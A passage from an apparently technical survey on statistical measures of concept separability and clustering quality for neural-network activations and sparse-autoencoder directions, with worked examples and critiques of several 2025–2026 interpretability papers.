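| Mahalanobis distance | Means and a shared covariance | Needed to convert the value into an error rate |
| AUROC | A score for each activation | None |
| Bhattacharyya coefficient | Both densities | None for the definition, but the usual formula assumes it |
| Lowest possible error | Both densities and how common the concept is | None for the definition, but the usual formula assumes it |

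The last two measures are hard to estimate without assuming a shape for the distributions. A histogram with just two bins per axis would have $2^{768}$ cells in a 768-dimensional space. Researchers must either project the activations onto a few directions, which can hide differences, or fit Gaussians and compute the measures from their formulas.

### The equal-variance Gaussian case

If both populations are Gaussian with the same covariance, each of these measures can be computed from any of the others. We can shift and rescale the activations along the Fisher direction so that those without the concept follow $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$ and those with it follow $\mathcal{N}(d', 1)$. If the two populations are equally common, the best threshold is midway between the means, and a fraction $\Phi(-d'/2)$ of each population falls on the wrong side, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function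 of the standard Gaussian.

The AUROC is the probability that a random activation from the population with the higher mean score has a higher score than a random activation from the other. The difference between the two scores has mean $d'$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so the AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$. The Bhattacharyya coefficient is $e^{-d'^2/8}$.

| $d'$ | Lowest possible error | AUROC | Bhattacharyya coefficient |
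|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.760 | 0.882 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.921 | 0.607 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.983 | 0.325 |

In the two-dimensional example above, switching from the difference of means to the Fisher direction cuts the error from 35% to 15%. The same conversion works for much weaker signals. *Dissociation of Attentional State and Behavioral Outcome Using Local Field Potentials*, a paper about electrical recordings from the brain, reports $d'$ values of up to about 0.3, which correspond to an AUROC of 0.58.

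For two equally common populations of any shape, the lowest possible error is at most half the Bhattacharyya coefficient. This bound is loose. At $d' = 3$ it is 16%, more than twice the actual minimum error.

### Rare concepts

Most concepts apply to a small fraction of activations. The AUROC does not depend on this fraction because it always compares one activation from each population. For example, if a direction separates French tokens from the rest of a corpus with a $d'$ of 3, the AUROC is 0.983 whether French makes up 1% of the tokens or 50%.

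A threshold midway between the means catches 93% of the 10,000 French tokens. It also flags 6.7% of the other 990,000 tokens, which is about 66,000 false alarms. Precision, the share of flagged tokens that are French, is therefore about 0.12. Moving the threshold up to the French mean cuts the false alarms to about 1,300 and raises precision to 0.79, but recall falls from 0.93 to 0.50 because half of the French tokens score below that mean.

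The error rate is no more informative here. A detector that never flags anything is wrong on 1% of tokens, compared with 6.7% for the midway threshold. The lowest possible error is 0.63%, at a threshold just above the French mean. Reaching 0.9 on both precision and recall would require a $d'$ of about 4.4, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.999. A detector of a rare concept can therefore have a high AUROC and still perform poorly, and the difference between 0.98 and 0.999 matters more than it seems. Precision and recall at a stated threshold, along with the concept's frequency, show the detector's performance much more clearly.

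### Other shapes

If the two populations have different covariances, no single standard deviation is right for both. One common version of $d'$ uses the root mean square of the two standard deviations, and another uses their average. *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions* calls these simple approximations that do not describe the exact separation. The best boundary between two Gaussians with different covariances is generally curved, and computing the exact error requires integrating each density on its own side of the curve. One can then convert the error into an equivalent $d'$, the value at which two equal-variance Gaussians would have the same error.

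The approximations can entirely miss that two populations are separable when their means are the same. For example, if two round Gaussians in 768 dimensions have the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 1.1 in every direction, their $d'$ is zero along every direction. Activations from the wider population still lie consistently farther from the mean, and a classifier that uses only this distance is wrong about 3% of the time. The effect would be weaker in real activations, which vary mostly in far fewer directions.

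**A heavy tail.** In the earlier example of a tail like those Goldberg and colleagues found, 10% of the activations with the concept follow $\mathcal{N}(5, 1)$, and the other 90% follow the background's $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$. $d'$, computed with the root mean square of the standard deviations, is 0.34. The Gaussian formulas then give an AUROC of 0.60 and an error of 43%, fairly close to the true values of 0.55 and 45%.

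The direction can still pick out some instances of the concept precisely, even though each of these numbers is close to what a useless direction would give. If the concept applies to 1% of activations, a threshold of 3.5 has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.09. For two equal-variance Gaussians with the same AUROC of 0.55, precision at that recall would be about 0.014. Such low recall can be enough for the highest-score rule, which needs only one activation per input.

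Suppose a direction runs from complaint to praise, with neutral text at 0, and the concept is "expresses an opinion". Neutral activations follow $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$, while opinionated ones are split equally between $\mathcal{N}(-3, 1)$ and $\mathcal{N}(3, 1)$. The means coincide, so $d'$ is 0 and the AUROC is 0.5, yet a detector that flags both extremes is wrong only about 9% of the time. The true Bhattacharyya coefficient is about 0.43, but fitting one Gaussian to each population and applying the Gaussian formula gives 0.76. Estimates of the coefficient can be badly wrong when they assume a distribution's shape, even though its definition does not.

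**Nested populations.** Suppose 1% of image patches show buses, 4% show other vehicles and 95% show no vehicle. A score that separates vehicles perfectly from everything else but ranks the vehicles at random has an AUROC of 0.98 as a bus detector, because only 4% of the patches without a bus show vehicles. Its expected precision is at most about 0.20, however high the threshold. The French example had almost the same AUROC, but a higher threshold raised its precision to 0.79. Testing whether a direction represents buses in particular requires comparing buses with other vehicles.

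Comparing "bus" directly with "vehicle" raises another problem because every bus is a vehicle, so the two populations overlap by definition. If a quarter of vehicle patches show buses, the Bhattacharyya coefficient between the two populations is at least 0.5, even if the bus population doesn't overlap with the car or train populations.

### Close centroids with little overlap

Distances between centroids are easy to compute, so researchers often use them as a rough guide to overlap. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) tested whether concepts with close centroids also have overlapping samples. They were studying *concept unlearning*, the attempt to stop an image generator from producing one concept, such as horses, without making it worse at producing others.

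For each concept, the team ran Stable Diffusion v1.4 on 50 prompts that differed between concepts only in the concept word. They recorded one activation per prompt halfway through denoising, averaged over image positions. For each target concept, they chose ten plausible neighbours and three unrelated controls. A candidate counted as a neighbour if the cosine distance between its centroid and the target's was smaller than it was for 75% of all centroid pairs in that pool.

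A separate estimator measured the overlap between samples. If $S_c$ is the set of activations for target $c$ and $\mathcal{N}(c)$ is its set of neighbours, the estimate is

$$\hat\kappa(c) = \frac{1}{|S_c|} \sum_{a \in S_c} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\, \min_{c' \in \mathcal{N}(c)}\; \min_{b \in S_{c'}} \operatorname{dist}(a, b) \le \rho_c \right].$$

This measure of overlap is the fraction of the target's activations that lie within a radius $\rho_c$ of at least one neighbour's activation. The radius is the median distance between pairs of the target's activations.

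"Castle" had six neighbours by the centroid rule: fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor and cathedral. Each covered 5–12% of the castle samples, and together they covered 27%. "Horse" had seven neighbours, which together covered 81% of the horse samples, and "mare" alone covered 78%. The two concepts had similar numbers of close centroids but very different overlap.

Some of the castle figures do not fit the published procedure. A fraction of 50 samples must be a multiple of 0.02, so 0.27 is impossible unless the team averaged several runs. Wang and colleagues also report that the estimate stayed at 0.27 under a stricter rule that left castle with one neighbour, even though no single neighbour covered more than 12%. The gap between castle and horse is large, but the exact castle value is uncertain.

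The estimates also depend on the denoising step and the layer. For "castle", the value was 0.77 at an early step, 0.27 at the midpoint and 0.20 later. Across six layers it ranged from 0 to 0.39, and at one layer "castle" overlapped its neighbours more than "cat" did. The ranking of the five main concepts was more stable across layers, with rank correlations of at least 0.80 between the main layer and each of the others.

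The estimator measures whether samples from the two concepts lie near each other, so $\hat\kappa$ can be high even when a classifier could separate them almost perfectly. It compares the *closest* of many distances with a *typical* one, and in high dimensions most of the distance between two samples comes from variation unrelated to the concept. Take two round Gaussians in 768 dimensions whose means are five standard deviations apart. With 50 samples from each and straight-line distance, $\hat\kappa$ would be close to 1, although a linear classifier could separate them with an error of 0.6%. A low value like castle's is more informative because high values are so easy to get.

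Still, the estimates predicted damage from unlearning. Wang and colleagues removed a target with STEREO, an aggressive unlearning method, then scored how well the model could still draw the target's neighbours, with the original model set at 100. The score was 32 for "castle" and fell steadily as overlap increased, reaching 2 for "dog", whose $\hat\kappa$ was 0.89. Five further concepts showed the same tendency across four methods, but the average score fell only from 65 to 59, and none of the correlations was significant on its own.

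### Locating where a concept forms

A separation measure can also show at which depth a network starts to distinguish a concept. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, applied one to 35 language models and seven concepts, including credibility, causation and negation. Each concept had 250 pairs of texts, one expressing the concept and the other serving as its contrast. Henry recorded the activation at the final token after every layer $l$ and computed

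$$S(l) = \frac{\lVert \mu_1^{(l)} - \mu_0^{(l)} \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_1^{(l)} + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_0^{(l)}\right)}}.$$

The denominator is the total spread within the two groups, summed over all directions. An algorithm finds the peaks in the curve of $S$ across layers and places a boundary at the lowest point between neighbouring peaks. Each stretch of layers between boundaries is a *Concept Allocation Zone*. Each concept had an average of 2.2 zones per model. In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, credibility had one zone peaking at layer 9 and a stronger one peaking at layer 45, where $S$ was 1.17. Because the zones always cover the whole network, a zone may not narrow down a concept's location much. Causation, for example, had a single zone spanning all 48 layers.

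As Henry acknowledges, $S$ is not the Fisher ratio and need not track separability when the spread is unequal. If both populations were spread equally in all of GPT-2-XL's 1,600 dimensions, an $S$ of 1.17 would mean a $d'$ of about 47 and practically no errors. If all the variation lay along the line between the means, the same $S$ would mean a $d'$ of 1.17 and an error rate of 28%.

Changes between layers are hard to interpret for the same reason. Suppose all 1,600 coordinates have variance 1, and in the next layer one coordinate unrelated to the concept grows to a standard deviation of 40. The total variance doubles and $S$ falls by 29%, but the Mahalanobis distance stays the same. If $S$ recovers in a later layer, the algorithm could report two zones for a concept whose separability never changed. This could happen in practice because language models commonly have a few very large coordinates.

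The method also assumes that the final token carries the concept, that a difference in means captures it, and that the pairs differ in the intended way. The last assumption failed for "moral valence". Its pairs mostly contrasted opposite moral judgements, so both texts expressed the concept, and $S$ measured the difference between good and bad. Human raters found this mistake, which no separation score could have revealed because such pairs are easy to separate.

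The layer with the highest separation may not give a lasting direction for the concept. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) reports an average cosine similarity of only 0.285 between the difference-of-means directions at the start and end of a zone, across 29 models and 17 concepts. Directions taken just after a zone worked better than those from its peak in 341 of 493 cases. They worked better than directions from control layers at a similar depth in only 263 cases, close to chance, which suggests that the advantage came mostly from probing later in the network rather than from the zone's boundary.

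The evidence that the zones mark meaningful places in a network is weak. Henry made seven predictions in advance, and the data confirmed none of them. One was that concepts would form in a consistent order across models. The median rank correlation with the average order was 0.05 using the depth of each concept's highest-scoring zone, and 0.43 using the depth of its tallest peak. Removing a concept's direction inside a zone reduces the concept's separation later in the network, but this test is partly circular because the direction removed is the same difference of means that defines $S$. In a small test on the models' next-token predictions, removing the direction at a peak had no more effect than removing it at matched control layers.

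## Scoring discovered clusters against known concepts

The separation index and related indices start from a known concept and measure how far its population lies from the rest. A clustering method instead returns unnamed groups of activations. *Internal indices* score these groups using only the distances between activations, while *external indices* compare them with human-supplied labels. Both kinds can mislead, for example by giving a correct clustering a poor score.

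### Indices that use only distances

The *silhouette* compares each activation's own cluster with the nearest alternative. Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, introduced it as a graphical aid for seeing which objects lie well inside their cluster and which lie between clusters. For activation $i$, let $a(i)$ be the mean distance to the other members of its cluster and $b(i)$ the mean distance to the members of the closest other cluster. Then

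$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. The score of a clustering is the average over all activations. An activation that is alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention.

Caliński and Harabasz proposed a ratio of variances in 1974. For $K$ clusters with sizes $n_k$ and centroids $m_k$, in a sample of $n$ activations with mean $m$,

$$CH = \frac{\sum_k n_k \lVert m_k - m\rVert^2 / (K-1)}{\sum_k \sum_{x \in k} \lVert x - m_k \rVert^2 / (n-K)}.$$

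Higher scores are better, and there is no upper limit. The sum in the denominator is the k-means objective, so for a fixed number of clusters, the index ranks clusterings by how well they minimize that objective.

The index of Davies and Bouldin (1979) uses the average distance $S_k$ from the members of cluster $k$ to their centroid:

$$DB = \frac{1}{K} \sum_k \max_{j \ne k} \frac{S_j + S_k}{\lVert m_j - m_k \rVert}.$$

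Each cluster contributes its worst ratio of spread to distance, so lower is better and 0 is the limit.

All three depend heavily on the number of dimensions. For example, a flat boundary can separate two equally common round Gaussians with 99.4% accuracy if they have variance 1 in each of 768 dimensions and a $d'$ of 5. Two activations from the same population have an expected squared distance of $2 \times 768 = 1{,}536$, and two from different populations have $1{,}536 + 25 = 1{,}561$. Distances in so many dimensions vary little around the square roots of these numbers, 39.2 and 39.5. Even the correct clustering therefore has an expected silhouette of about $0.32/39.5$, or 0.008.

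Projecting the same activations onto the line through the two means removes 767 directions that contain only noise and greatly improves every index. The table assumes 10,000 activations with the correct labels.

| Index | All 768 dimensions | Line through the means |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette (higher is better) | 0.008 | 0.76 |
| Davies–Bouldin (lower is better) | 11.1 | 0.32 |
| Caliński–Harabasz (higher is better) | 81 | 62,500 |

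For two round populations in $d$ dimensions whose means are $d'$ standard deviations apart, the silhouette is roughly $d'^2/4d$ while it is small. For the silhouette to reach 0.5 in 768 dimensions, the means would have to be 68 standard deviations apart. Real activations have fewer effective dimensions, so dimensionality lowers their silhouette less.

A high silhouette doesn't show that clusters exist, either. Activations spread evenly along a line segment have no gaps, so any cut between them is arbitrary. Yet cutting the segment in the middle gives a silhouette of 0.63, far higher than that of two nearly separate populations in 768 dimensions.

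Comparing silhouette scores within one space is safer. Splitting a single round Gaussian in 768 dimensions through the middle gives a silhouette of about 0.0008, a tenth of the score for the two real populations. A researcher could therefore compare a clustering's score with the score the same method gets on structureless data of the same size and dimension. This baseline would not correct for an irrelevant direction with high variance. In many dimensions, the silhouette of an even two-way split depends almost entirely on the distance between the two centroids, so a wide spread in sentence length can give the wrong split a higher score, just as it can lead k-means to the wrong split.

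### Indices that use labels

Let $n_{kc}$ be the number of activations in cluster $k$ with label $c$. *Purity* gives every cluster its most common label and counts how many activations this gets right:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_k \max_c n_{kc}.$$

Purity never falls when a cluster is split, and it reaches 1 if every activation has a cluster to itself. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, therefore scored two properties. *Homogeneity* is high if each cluster contains few labels, and *completeness* is high if each label falls in few clusters. With $H$ for entropy and $I$ for the mutual information between labels $C$ and clusters $K$,

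$$h = \frac{I(C;K)}{H(C)}, \qquad c = \frac{I(C;K)}{H(K)}, \qquad V = \frac{2hc}{h+c}.$$

Mutual information needs a division like this because, as *Community detection algorithms* (2009) points out, it has the same value for every refinement of the correct partition. *Normalised mutual information* (NMI) divides mutual information by an average of the two entropies. Strehl and Ghosh used the geometric mean in 2003. The arithmetic mean is also common and makes NMI identical to $V$, so reporting both may be redundant.

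The *Rand index* of 1971 counts pairs of activations. A pair agrees if its members share both a cluster and a label, or share neither. The index is the fraction of pairs that agree, and it is high even for useless clusterings. With 20 equally common labels and 20 random clusters of equal size, about 90% of pairs agree, nearly all because they share neither. Hubert and Arabie's *adjusted Rand index* (ARI), from 1985, subtracts what chance would produce. Let $a$ be the number of pairs that share both cluster and label, $P$ the number that share a cluster, $Q$ the number that share a label, and $N$ the number of all pairs:

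$$\text{ARI} = \frac{a - PQ/N}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q) - PQ/N}.$$

Identical partitions score 1 and random ones average 0.

### How population overlap lowers the ceiling

An external index compares clusters with labels, so population overlap limits the score of even a perfect method. Suppose two equally common Gaussians of equal variance have a $d'$ of 2. The best boundary assigns a fraction $p = 0.841$ of the activations correctly. Two activations with the same label land in the same cluster with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Half of all pairs share a label and half share a cluster, so the ARI is

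$$\frac{\tfrac12\left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right] - \tfrac14}{\tfrac12 - \tfrac14} = (2p-1)^2 \approx 0.47.$$

The ceiling depends on the index as well as on the overlap:

| $d'$ | Purity | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

An ARI of 0.45 is close to the best possible at a $d'$ of 2 but poor at a $d'$ of 5. Reporting the score of a classifier trained on the same labels would help readers judge the clustering's score, although the classifier only estimates the best possible score.

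Rare concepts complicate the comparison. In the earlier example, where French tokens have a frequency of 1% and a $d'$ of 3, cutting midway between the means produces two clusters that both consist mostly of tokens from other languages. Purity is 0.99, the same as for a single cluster containing every token, and the ARI is 0.19. Moving the cut along the same direction to the French mean raises the ARI to 0.61, even though half of the French tokens now fall on the wrong side.

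### Two concepts and one partition

Co-occurrence causes trouble even without population overlap. Suppose half of the activations are French, half are legal, and the two concepts are independent, so the four combinations are equally common. Suppose also that each combination forms a perfectly separate group. The table scores three possible outputs against the label "French".

| Clusters found | Purity | Homogeneity | Completeness | ARI |
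|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, not French | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four combinations | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Legal, not legal | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The clustering separates legal from non-legal text without error, yet it scores no better than random assignment against labels for a different concept. A low score against one set of labels may therefore only mean that the method divided the activations by another property.

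Averaging over concepts doesn't fix this. Against "legal", the two-way clusterings swap scores, so each has an average ARI of 0.5 over the two concepts. The clustering into four combinations also averages 0.5, so a method that misses one concept completely gets the same average as a method that separates every combination. With $m$ independent balanced concepts, the clustering into all $2^m$ combinations has an ARI of $2^{1-m}$ against each concept. For ten concepts that is 0.002, while purity remains 1.

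Using the combinations themselves as labels would give the four-way clustering full marks. It would also require annotating every concept on every activation.

### Indices for overlapping labels

Network researchers faced the problem of scoring overlapping groups earlier, because one person can belong to several communities. They record membership in a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each object and a column for each group, so a row can contain several ones. Thresholding an SAE's latents produces the same kind of table. *Overlapping Community Detection in Networks* (2011) names the Omega index and a version of NMI as the two most widely used ways to compare such tables.

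**The Omega index**, from Collins and Dent (1988), repairs the Rand index's assumption that a pair either shares a group or does not. It counts *how many* groups the pair shares. If $u$ is the fraction of pairs with the same count in both tables, and $e$ is the fraction expected by chance,

$$\Omega = \frac{u - e}{1 - e}.$$

For clusters that do not overlap, the Omega index equals the ARI. It gives no partial credit, so a pair that shares five concepts and four clusters counts as a complete failure. McDaid, Greene and Hurley (2011) observe in *Normalized Mutual Information to evaluate overlapping community finding algorithms* that a random pair will probably share no groups, even if most objects belong to many. A small minority of pairs therefore determines most of the score.

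**Extended BCubed** gives partial credit. BCubed comes from work on coreference, the grouping of expressions that refer to the same thing. It computes precision and recall for each item and averages them. The extended version gives a pair of items that shares $g$ clusters and $l$ concepts a precision of $\min(g,l)/g$ and a recall of $\min(g,l)/l$. For example, two French contracts share two concepts, so if they share only one cluster, their precision is 1 and their recall is one half. The index isn't corrected for chance, so a single cluster containing every item scores 0.67 against a balanced "French" label, where the ARI is 0.

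**Overlapping mutual information** compares columns instead of pairs. Lancichinetti, Fortunato and Kertész proposed a version in 2009, and McDaid and colleagues corrected a flaw in it. Let $X$ be the table of true groups and $Y$ the table of discovered ones. For each true group, the method looks for the discovered group that leaves the least uncertainty about membership, and adds up what remains:

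$$H(X \mid Y) = \sum_i \min_j H(X_i \mid Y_j).$$

A group that is almost the complement of the true one would also leave little uncertainty. The definition excludes such matches, so a latent that fires on everything *except* French does not count as having found French. The same calculation in the other direction gives $H(Y \mid X)$, and

$$I(X\!:\!Y) = \tfrac12\left[H(X) - H(X \mid Y) + H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)\right].$$

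The 2009 version normalised each direction separately and averaged the results. If a method returns a single correct group and misses all the others, one direction is perfect and contributes 0.5 to the score. McDaid and colleagues demonstrated this with 200 objects in 20 groups of ten, where finding only one group scored about 0.5. This flaw matters for feature discovery because a method could return one excellent latent and miss every other concept. Dividing $I(X\!:\!Y)$ by the larger of $H(X)$ and $H(Y)$ instead makes the score rise linearly with the number of correct groups.

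Returning to French and legal text, these two indices can score an output against both concepts at once:

| Groups found | Omega | Overlapping mutual information (corrected) |
|---|---|---|
| French; legal | 1 | 1 |
| Legal only | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Four separate combinations | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Both indices distinguish the cases that the average ARI could not. They also rank finding one concept above clustering the texts into all four combinations. That order makes sense if the aim is to find the concepts, since none of the four clusters is "French" or "legal". Someone who wants to separate every kind of text might prefer the opposite order.

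**The generalised Rand index** extends pair counting to soft membership. *Comparing Hard and Overlapping Clusterings* (Horta and Campello, 2015) reviews many earlier attempts at this and finds that several do not reach their maximum when a clustering is compared with itself. For example, suppose a mixture gives two activations responsibilities of one half for each of two components. Multiplying the responsibilities and summing over the components gives 0.5 as the degree to which the pair shares a component. When this clustering is compared with itself, the Rand formula gives an agreement of $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ rather than the maximum of 1.

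Horta and Campello's index avoids this fault, and its adjusted form also corrects for chance. They prove that the adjusted form equals the ARI when every object has exactly one label. In a comparison with 32 other measures, it was the only one whose average stayed constant for random clusterings of every type they tried. The index accepts degrees of membership between 0 and 1 that need not add up to one, so SAE latents fit after rescaling. However, every object must belong to at least one group. An English novel is neither "French" nor "legal", so it would need an extra group for "neither". McDaid and colleagues allow objects that belong to no group.

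Other general families include the one in Rabbany and Zaïane's *A General Clustering Agreement Index*, which has the ARI and NMI as special cases. All of these indices still need a full list of concepts, because they count a real concept that a method finds as an error if the annotators did not label it.

### Clustering indices on trained networks

Internal and external indices can rank methods in opposite orders. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) describe a system in which language-model agents look for features and test explanations of them. To check the system's search step, they generated 500 prompts in each of 20 languages and represented each prompt by its SAE latents at layer 0 of a Gemma 2 model. They clustered the 10,000 prompts with k-means, agglomerative clustering and a nearest-neighbour graph.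 The graph links each prompt to its closest neighbours, and an algorithm then looks for groups with many internal links.

| Method | ARI | NMI | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour graph | 0.315 | 0.536 | 0.005 |
| Agglomerative | 0.130 | 0.304 | 0.078 |
| K-means | 0.118 | 0.278 | 0.112 |
| Random assignment | 0.000 | 0.007 | −0.042 |

Silhouette ranks the three real methods in the reverse order of their agreement, so anyone using it to choose between them without labels would have picked k-means, which has the worst agreement. Silhouette favours compact groups around a centre, which k-means is designed to produce, whereas a graph-based method can follow a long or curved group from neighbour to neighbour. The k-means clusters may still be meaningful despite their low ARI, because they may follow topic or length, as in the example where a correct clustering by "legal" scored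 0 against "French".

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also varied the settings of the graph method on a smaller set of 17 languages with 200 prompts each. The ARI fell to between 0.016 and 0.031, while silhouettes rose to between 0.29 and 0.43. They attribute the lower ARI to the smaller amount of data, but the method also returned between 185 and 396 clusters for 17 languages, which would by itself reduce the ARI severely. NMI stayed between 0.15 and 0.18 and tended to rise with the number of clusters. They interpret this rise as finer distinctions within languages, but chance is a simpler explanation for much of it. Their default settings gave 271 clusters and an NMI of 0.167. A random division of the same 3,400 prompts into 271 equal clusters would have an NMI of about 0.17, or somewhat less if the clusters were unequal in size. The ARI is the better guide here because it corrects for chance.

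In robotics, Wulff, Lanza and colleagues (2026) relied on internal indices in *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models*. They studied GR00T N1.5, an NVIDIA model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. One part processes the images and text, and another, the action decoder, refines random noise into a movement in four steps. Wulff and colleagues clustered 24,000 activations from each layer they examined. They compared the decoder's activations with a "weighted" alternative that weights each image or text token by the decoder's attention to it. They tried both with and without PCA reduction to 100 dimensions. The table shows averages over layers and steps.

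| Setup | Silhouette | Davies–Bouldin | Caliński–Harabasz | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.084 | 1.47 | 402 | 15,704 |
| Weighted | 0.136 | 1.36 | 56 | 3,835 |
| PCA | 0.132 | 1.59 | 1,064 | 26 |
| Weighted and PCA | 0.164 | 1.47 | 1,651 | 7 |

The three indices rank the setups differently. The weighted setup without PCA ranks first on Davies–Bouldin but last on Caliński–Harabasz. Wulff and colleagues suspect that single-member clusters inflated the baseline's Caliński–Harabasz score. These clusters also affect the silhouette score, because each activation in one counts as 0. With 15,704 clusters for 24,000 activations, at least 7,400 activations must be in single-member clusters. Some of the 62% gain in silhouette from weighting may therefore reflect only a drop in the number of such clusters.

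The weighted setup also clusters different data, namely reweighted activations from the part of the model that processes images and text, so a better score doesn't mean that the decoder's own activations became better organised. Wulff and colleagues had a vision-language model name the clusters and measured how well each name matched the video frames. Weighting did not raise this match at any of the four decoder layers they report, and the differences were mostly within the variation between clusters. The names were similar, mostly about picking up objects and putting them in a container. Because the recordings came from 24 known tasks, Wulff and colleagues could have tested the clusters more directly by computing an ARI against the task labels.

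A method can also fail to find clusters because the network represents a quantity that varies continuously. In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that decodes radio signals. They summarised each input by the distribution of activations in every channel of a layer, then applied HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions and leaves other points unassigned. With the settings recommended for an earlier version of the method, HDBSCAN left 59–97% of the inputs unassigned.

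When the algorithm was tuned to leave out fewer samples, it put nearly all of them into one cluster. In one example, the earlier method produced clusters of 38,373, seven and six samples. Tuononen and colleagues scored the results with DBCV, an internal index that compares the density inside clusters with the density between them and has a maximum of 1. The earlier method scored 0.056 and their own scored 0.014. A two-dimensional map of the activations instead showed a continuous band ordered by signal-to-noise ratio. This fits the behavior of conventional receivers, which adapt gradually to noise without switching between distinct regimes.

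The low internal scores were informative here because there were no clusters to find, but they were less useful for choosing between the two methods. Tuononen and colleagues gave both methods signals whose echoes arrived over a much longer stretch of time than in the training data. The new method was better at recognising unfamiliar input in this test, despite its lower DBCV. It assigned only two of the unfamiliar signals to its clusters, while the earlier method assigned 15.6% of them. On familiar signals, the new method assigned 79% and the earlier one 92%.

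The map also needs some caution because UMAP, the technique used to make it, can split a continuous shape into pieces. When Tuononen and colleagues used UMAP to reduce another layer to five dimensions before clustering, they got 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning. Without UMAP, they got 139 clusters that were more interpretable.

For a continuous property, predicting its value from the activations is a better test than clustering. Tuononen and colleagues trained separate models to predict two other properties of the radio channel, the spread of echo delays and the speed of the user's device. Neither model generalised to new data, and the delay-spread predictions stayed close to the average. The layers they tested probably do not encode these properties in a form that is easy to read out. If so, no clustering of those activations could have recovered them.

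## Matching discovered directions to true ones

Clustering indices compare groups of activations. For a method that returns directions, such as an SAE, a more natural test compares the learned directions with the true ones. That requires artificial activations, where the true directions are known. For a real network, researchers have at best labels, so they measure how well each latent detects a labelled concept.

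### The mean correlation coefficient

The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) measures how closely a dictionary's directions match the true ones. MCC also stands for the Matthews correlation coefficient, an unrelated score for classifiers. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) calculates the mean correlation coefficient for artificial activations in three steps. Let $d_1, \dots, d_N$ be the true directions and $w_1, \dots, w_L$ the learned ones, all of length one.

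1. Compute the absolute cosine similarity $|w_j^\top d_i|$ of every learned direction with every true one.
2. Pair learned with true directions so that no direction appears in two pairs and the total similarity is as large as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying them all.
3. Average the similarities of the pairs:

$$\frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |w_j^\top d_i|.$$

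Some researchers pair directions greedily instead. *Semantic Convergence* (2025), which compares SAEs from different language models, repeatedly takes the most similar pair still available. This can miss the matching with the highest average similarity. Suppose one learned direction has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with two true ones, and another has similarities of 0.8 and 0.1 with the same two. The greedy method takes the 0.9, which leaves only the 0.1, for an average of 0.5. The Hungarian algorithm takes both 0.8s, for an average of 0.8.

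Because step 1 takes the absolute value, a latent that points exactly away from "French" counts as a perfect match. But SAE latents cannot have negative activations, and this one would tend to fire where French is absent.

The score also needs a random baseline, because random directions score higher in small toy models than in high-dimensional ones. In 768 dimensions, the best of 4,096 random directions has an absolute similarity of about 0.14 with a given true direction. In three dimensions, a single random pair averages 0.5, and choosing the best pairing raises the figure further.

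Dividing by the smaller of $L$ and $N$ means that neither surplus latents nor missed concepts lower the score. A dictionary whose only direction is correct gets 1, however many concepts it misses. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, where a representation that kept only one of ten true factors still scored 1.

Their version of the coefficient compares strengths instead of directions. Each entry in the table is the correlation, across activations, between the strength of a latent and the strength of a concept. When concepts co-occur, this version can give high scores to latents that mix them. Suppose two latents respond to French and legal text with strengths $2F + L$ and $F + 2L$, where $F$ and $L$ are the strengths of the two concepts and have equal variance. If the concepts are uncorrelated, each latent has a correlation of 0.89 with its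 own concept. If the concepts have a correlation of 0.8, that rises to 0.98, although the latents mix them in the same proportions. Joshi and colleagues prove that the score of such mixtures approaches 1 as the concepts become perfectly correlated, and it reached 0.97 in their simulations. The version based on directions would stay at 0.89 here if the true directions are at right angles.

Small samples also inflate correlations. Joshi and colleagues report a score of 0.83 for pure noise with only twice as many samples as latents. Their sample was probably very small, since their approximation for noise, $\sqrt{2 \ln m / n}$ with $m$ latents and $n$ samples, gives about 0.21 for 100 latents and 200 samples. Rare concepts worsen the problem. If a concept applies to two activations out of 500, a latent that fires only on one of those two has a correlation of 0.71 with it.

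Both versions assume one latent per concept. Joshi and colleagues spread each factor over several codes, such as its sine and cosine. The score fell from about 0.85 with two codes per factor to about 0.65 with ten, even though the codes together determined every factor. Predicting the concept from all the latents at once avoids this penalty but cannot show whether any single latent represents the concept.

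As a compromise, Rocchi and colleagues count a labelled direction $v$ as recovered if it is close to a sum $\sum_i \alpha_i w_i$ of learned directions with non-negative weights $\alpha_i$. The test is informative only if the sum uses few directions. Without this limit, such sums almost certainly reach every point in the space when the number of random directions is well over twice the number of dimensions.

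### Three concepts and four learned directions

A small example shows how much depends on the pairing rule. Take three true directions at right angles, for "French", "legal" and "past tense", and suppose a method returns $w_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, $w_2 = (0.96, 0.28, 0)$, $w_3 = (0.96, 0, 0.28)$ and $w_4 = (0, 0.8, 0.6)$. The similarities are:

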